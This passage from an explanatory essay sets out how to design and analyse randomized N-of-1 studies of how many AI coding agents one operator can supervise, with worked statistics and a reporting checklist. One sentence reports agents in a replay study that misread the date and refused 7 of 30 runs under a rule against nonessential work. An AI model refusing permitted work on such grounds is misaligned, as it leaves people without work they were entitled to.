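Learning distorts the comparison less when the conditions alternate quickly in random order. In medicine, a randomized experiment that switches one patient between treatments several times is called an N-of-1 trial. To test an operator this way, the researcher could group the days in consecutive pairs and toss a coin to decide on which day of each pair she supervises two agents and on which six. She can't have learned much between Monday and Tuesday. The coin toss also stops the researcher from choosing when to switch, which *Single-Case Experimental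 Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions* warns is a source of bias.

Daily switching, however, worsens carryover, meaning effects of one condition that linger into the next, such as fatigue or a pile of unread changes. In randomized pairs, a two-agent day follows a six-agent day about three quarters of the time, so carryover from six-agent days would mostly affect two-agent days. Results with two agents would then look worse than they should, and the difference between the conditions would look too small. To limit this, the operator can close all runs each evening and set unfinished work aside. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) also describes leaving a gap between treatments, called a washout period, or discarding measurements from the start of each period. A free day after every working day would double the length of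 the study, so discarding the first hour of measurements each day is more practical.

Some effects are too slow for this design. According to *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (2023), most N-of-1 designs need a treatment that takes effect and stops quickly. Alternating days could therefore measure the immediate strain of running six agents, but it can't show whether months of it would make an operator worse at reading code. To test that, researchers would have to assign different operators to different numbers of agents for months.

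A new model version could also arrive partway through the study. A change between pairs affects both conditions about equally, and the plan can require repeating any pair it interrupts. Freezing the model avoids this problem, but the researcher also has to freeze the agents' environment. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed old tasks, the agents read the current date from the computer, concluded that long-past deadlines were close, and declined 7 of the 30 main runs under a rule against nonessential work.

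The person directing the agents necessarily knows how many there are. She may try harder on six-agent days to show that she can do it, or relax on two-agent days. Blinding the reviewers keeps her hopes from influencing the grading, but they can still affect how she works. The attention log would at least show whether she worked differently.

### Forty days with one operator

Suppose an operator completes 40 days in 20 such pairs, with three planted defects a day. She catches 54 of 60 with two agents (90%) and 42 of 60 with six (70%), a difference of 20 percentage points. If she catches or misses each defect independently of the others, the standard error of the difference is

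√(0.9 × 0.1 / 60 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 60) = 0.071

or 7.1 points. A rough 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or 6 to 34 points.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because a bad night's sleep or an afternoon emergency can affect the operator's chance of catching several defects on the same day. The researcher tossed a coin for each pair of days, so the analysis should compare days rather than individual defects, as a randomization test does. If the number of agents made no difference, the operator would have caught the same defects on each day whichever way the coin fell. The researcher therefore swaps the labels "two" and "six" within the pairs in every possible way, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, schedules. The p-value is the share of these schedules in which the difference between two-agent and six-agent days is at least as large as the one observed.

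The same totals can give very different answers:

| How her misses fell | Pairs in which she caught more with two agents | Pairs in which she caught more with six | Ties | One-sided p-value | 95% interval from daily differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over many days | 12 | 2 | 6 | 0.005 | 7 to 33 points |
| All on eight bad days | 6 | 2 | 12 | 0.14 | −9 to 49 points |

In both rows, she caught 54 defects with two agents and 42 with six. In the first row, she caught two more defects with two agents than with six in two of the 12 pairs, and the other differences are all one defect. In the second, she missed all three defects on six of the six-agent days and two of the two-agent days, and caught everything on the other 32. All the evidence in the second row therefore comes from eight days, and counting the 120 defects separately would make it look much stronger than it is.

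A randomization test also needs enough possible schedules. Tanious and Onghena describe a hormone trial with six measurements and only 14 permitted orders, so its p-value could never be lower than 1/14, or about 0.07, however well the treatment worked. Four pairs of days allow only 16 schedules, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or about 0.06, which is also above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Even a clear difference between two agents and six doesn't show how many agents the operator can supervise. Suppose the standard is catching 85% of defects, and assume independence again. With six agents, her true rate is probably between 57% and 81%, so she fails. With two, it is probably between 80% and 96%, so she may pass, but 40 days weren't enough to prove it. Finding the largest number of agents she can supervise to that standard would require testing three, four and five as well.

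The standard should also limit how many mistakes reach users, because more agents make more mistakes. If each agent makes one serious mistake a day and she catches real mistakes at the same rates, 0.2 a day would reach users with two agents and 1.8 with six. That is nine times as many, because there are three times as many agents and her catch rate is 20 points lower.

The 20 coin tosses support a conclusion about her other working days under similar conditions, but not about other people, because the calculation involves only her.

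### How much a perfect score proves

If an operator takes a shorter test and catches all *n* defects, the exact 95% confidence interval for her catch rate starts at 0.025 to the power 1/*n*. At that rate, she would catch *n* independent defects in a row only 2.5% of the time.

If the operator catches 10 out of 10 planted defects, that lower limit is about 69%, and if she catches 24 out of 24, it is about 86%. Catching all three planted defects on each of eight days would therefore just meet the 85% standard, although she could still be missing one defect in seven. To show that she catches at least 95%, she would need to catch 72 in a row, and to show 99%, she would need 367. These limits are also less reliable if her performance varies from day to day, because catches on the same day are then not independent.

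### Why the study needs several operators

Operators probably differ a great deal. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. How often people used AI agents made no clear difference, so a volunteer who has run agents daily for a year isn't necessarily a good supervisor.

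If the capacity of individual operators varied with a standard deviation of 3 agents, a study that measured 16 operators perfectly would estimate the average with a standard error of 3 / √16 = 0.75 agents. If the average came out at five, the 95% interval would run from about 3.4 to 6.6. Halving the standard error would take 64 operators. The larger sample wouldn't reduce the differences between people. If capacity followed a bell curve, about a third of operators would still have a capacity below two agents or above eight.

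Any measurement of capacity will have some error. If that error has a standard deviation of 4 agents, the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the standard error with 16 operators rises to 1.25. Testing each operator for more days would reduce the measurement error, and adding operators would average out both that error and the differences between operators. Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2024), in *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology*, explain that combining people's trials allows inferences about the population they come from. If all 16 operators are enthusiasts who volunteered, those inferences apply only to similar volunteers.

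Sixteen operators working 40 days each comes to 640 days, or almost three years of one person's work, not counting the time needed to write the defects and grade the changes. A large software company could staff that more easily than an independent researcher could. Results from one operator's 40 days would still be worth publishing, especially if she used a protocol that others could repeat, so that their results could be combined.

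### What to report from a single case

Most people who run several agents will never do any of this, but they can still publish a more useful case. Researchers who run single-case experiments already have checklists for what to report, such as *The Single-Case Reporting Guideline In BEhavioural Interventions (SCRIBE) 2016 Statement*. Checklists don't guarantee compliance: De Carvalho and colleagues cite a review in which 48% of medical N-of-1 publications left out the raw data. A short list has a better chance:

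| What to report | Cost | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| What N counts (runs, programs, helpers or open sessions), with the average and the peak | Minutes, if the sessions have timestamps | Readers can compare the case with others |
| Hours of attention, including reading | A timer or screen log every day | Separates supervising more agents from working longer |
| Abandoned work | A list of tasks kept from the first day | Gives finished work a denominator |
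| Escaped defects, with how long and how hard anyone looked | Weeks of follow-up and some outside review | The only item on the list that measures missed errors |
| Model versions and dates | Almost nothing | Separates a better model from a better way of working |
| Who judged quality, and what they knew | One sentence, or a reviewer's time if the answer is only the operator | Readers can decide how far to trust the judgment |

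Model versions and the meaning of N are so easy to report that there is little excuse for leaving them out. Abandoned work is also easy to report, but only if the author starts a list on the first day, because people forget what they gave up on. Logging attention every day is a nuisance, but a rough figure is much better than none.

Escaped defects are the most useful thing to measure, but they also take the most effort. An author with a limited budget could ask a colleague to review 30 randomly chosen merged changes for 15 minutes each, which would take seven and a half hours. Even if the colleague finds nothing wrong, as many as 12% of all merged changes could still have a defect that such a review would catch.
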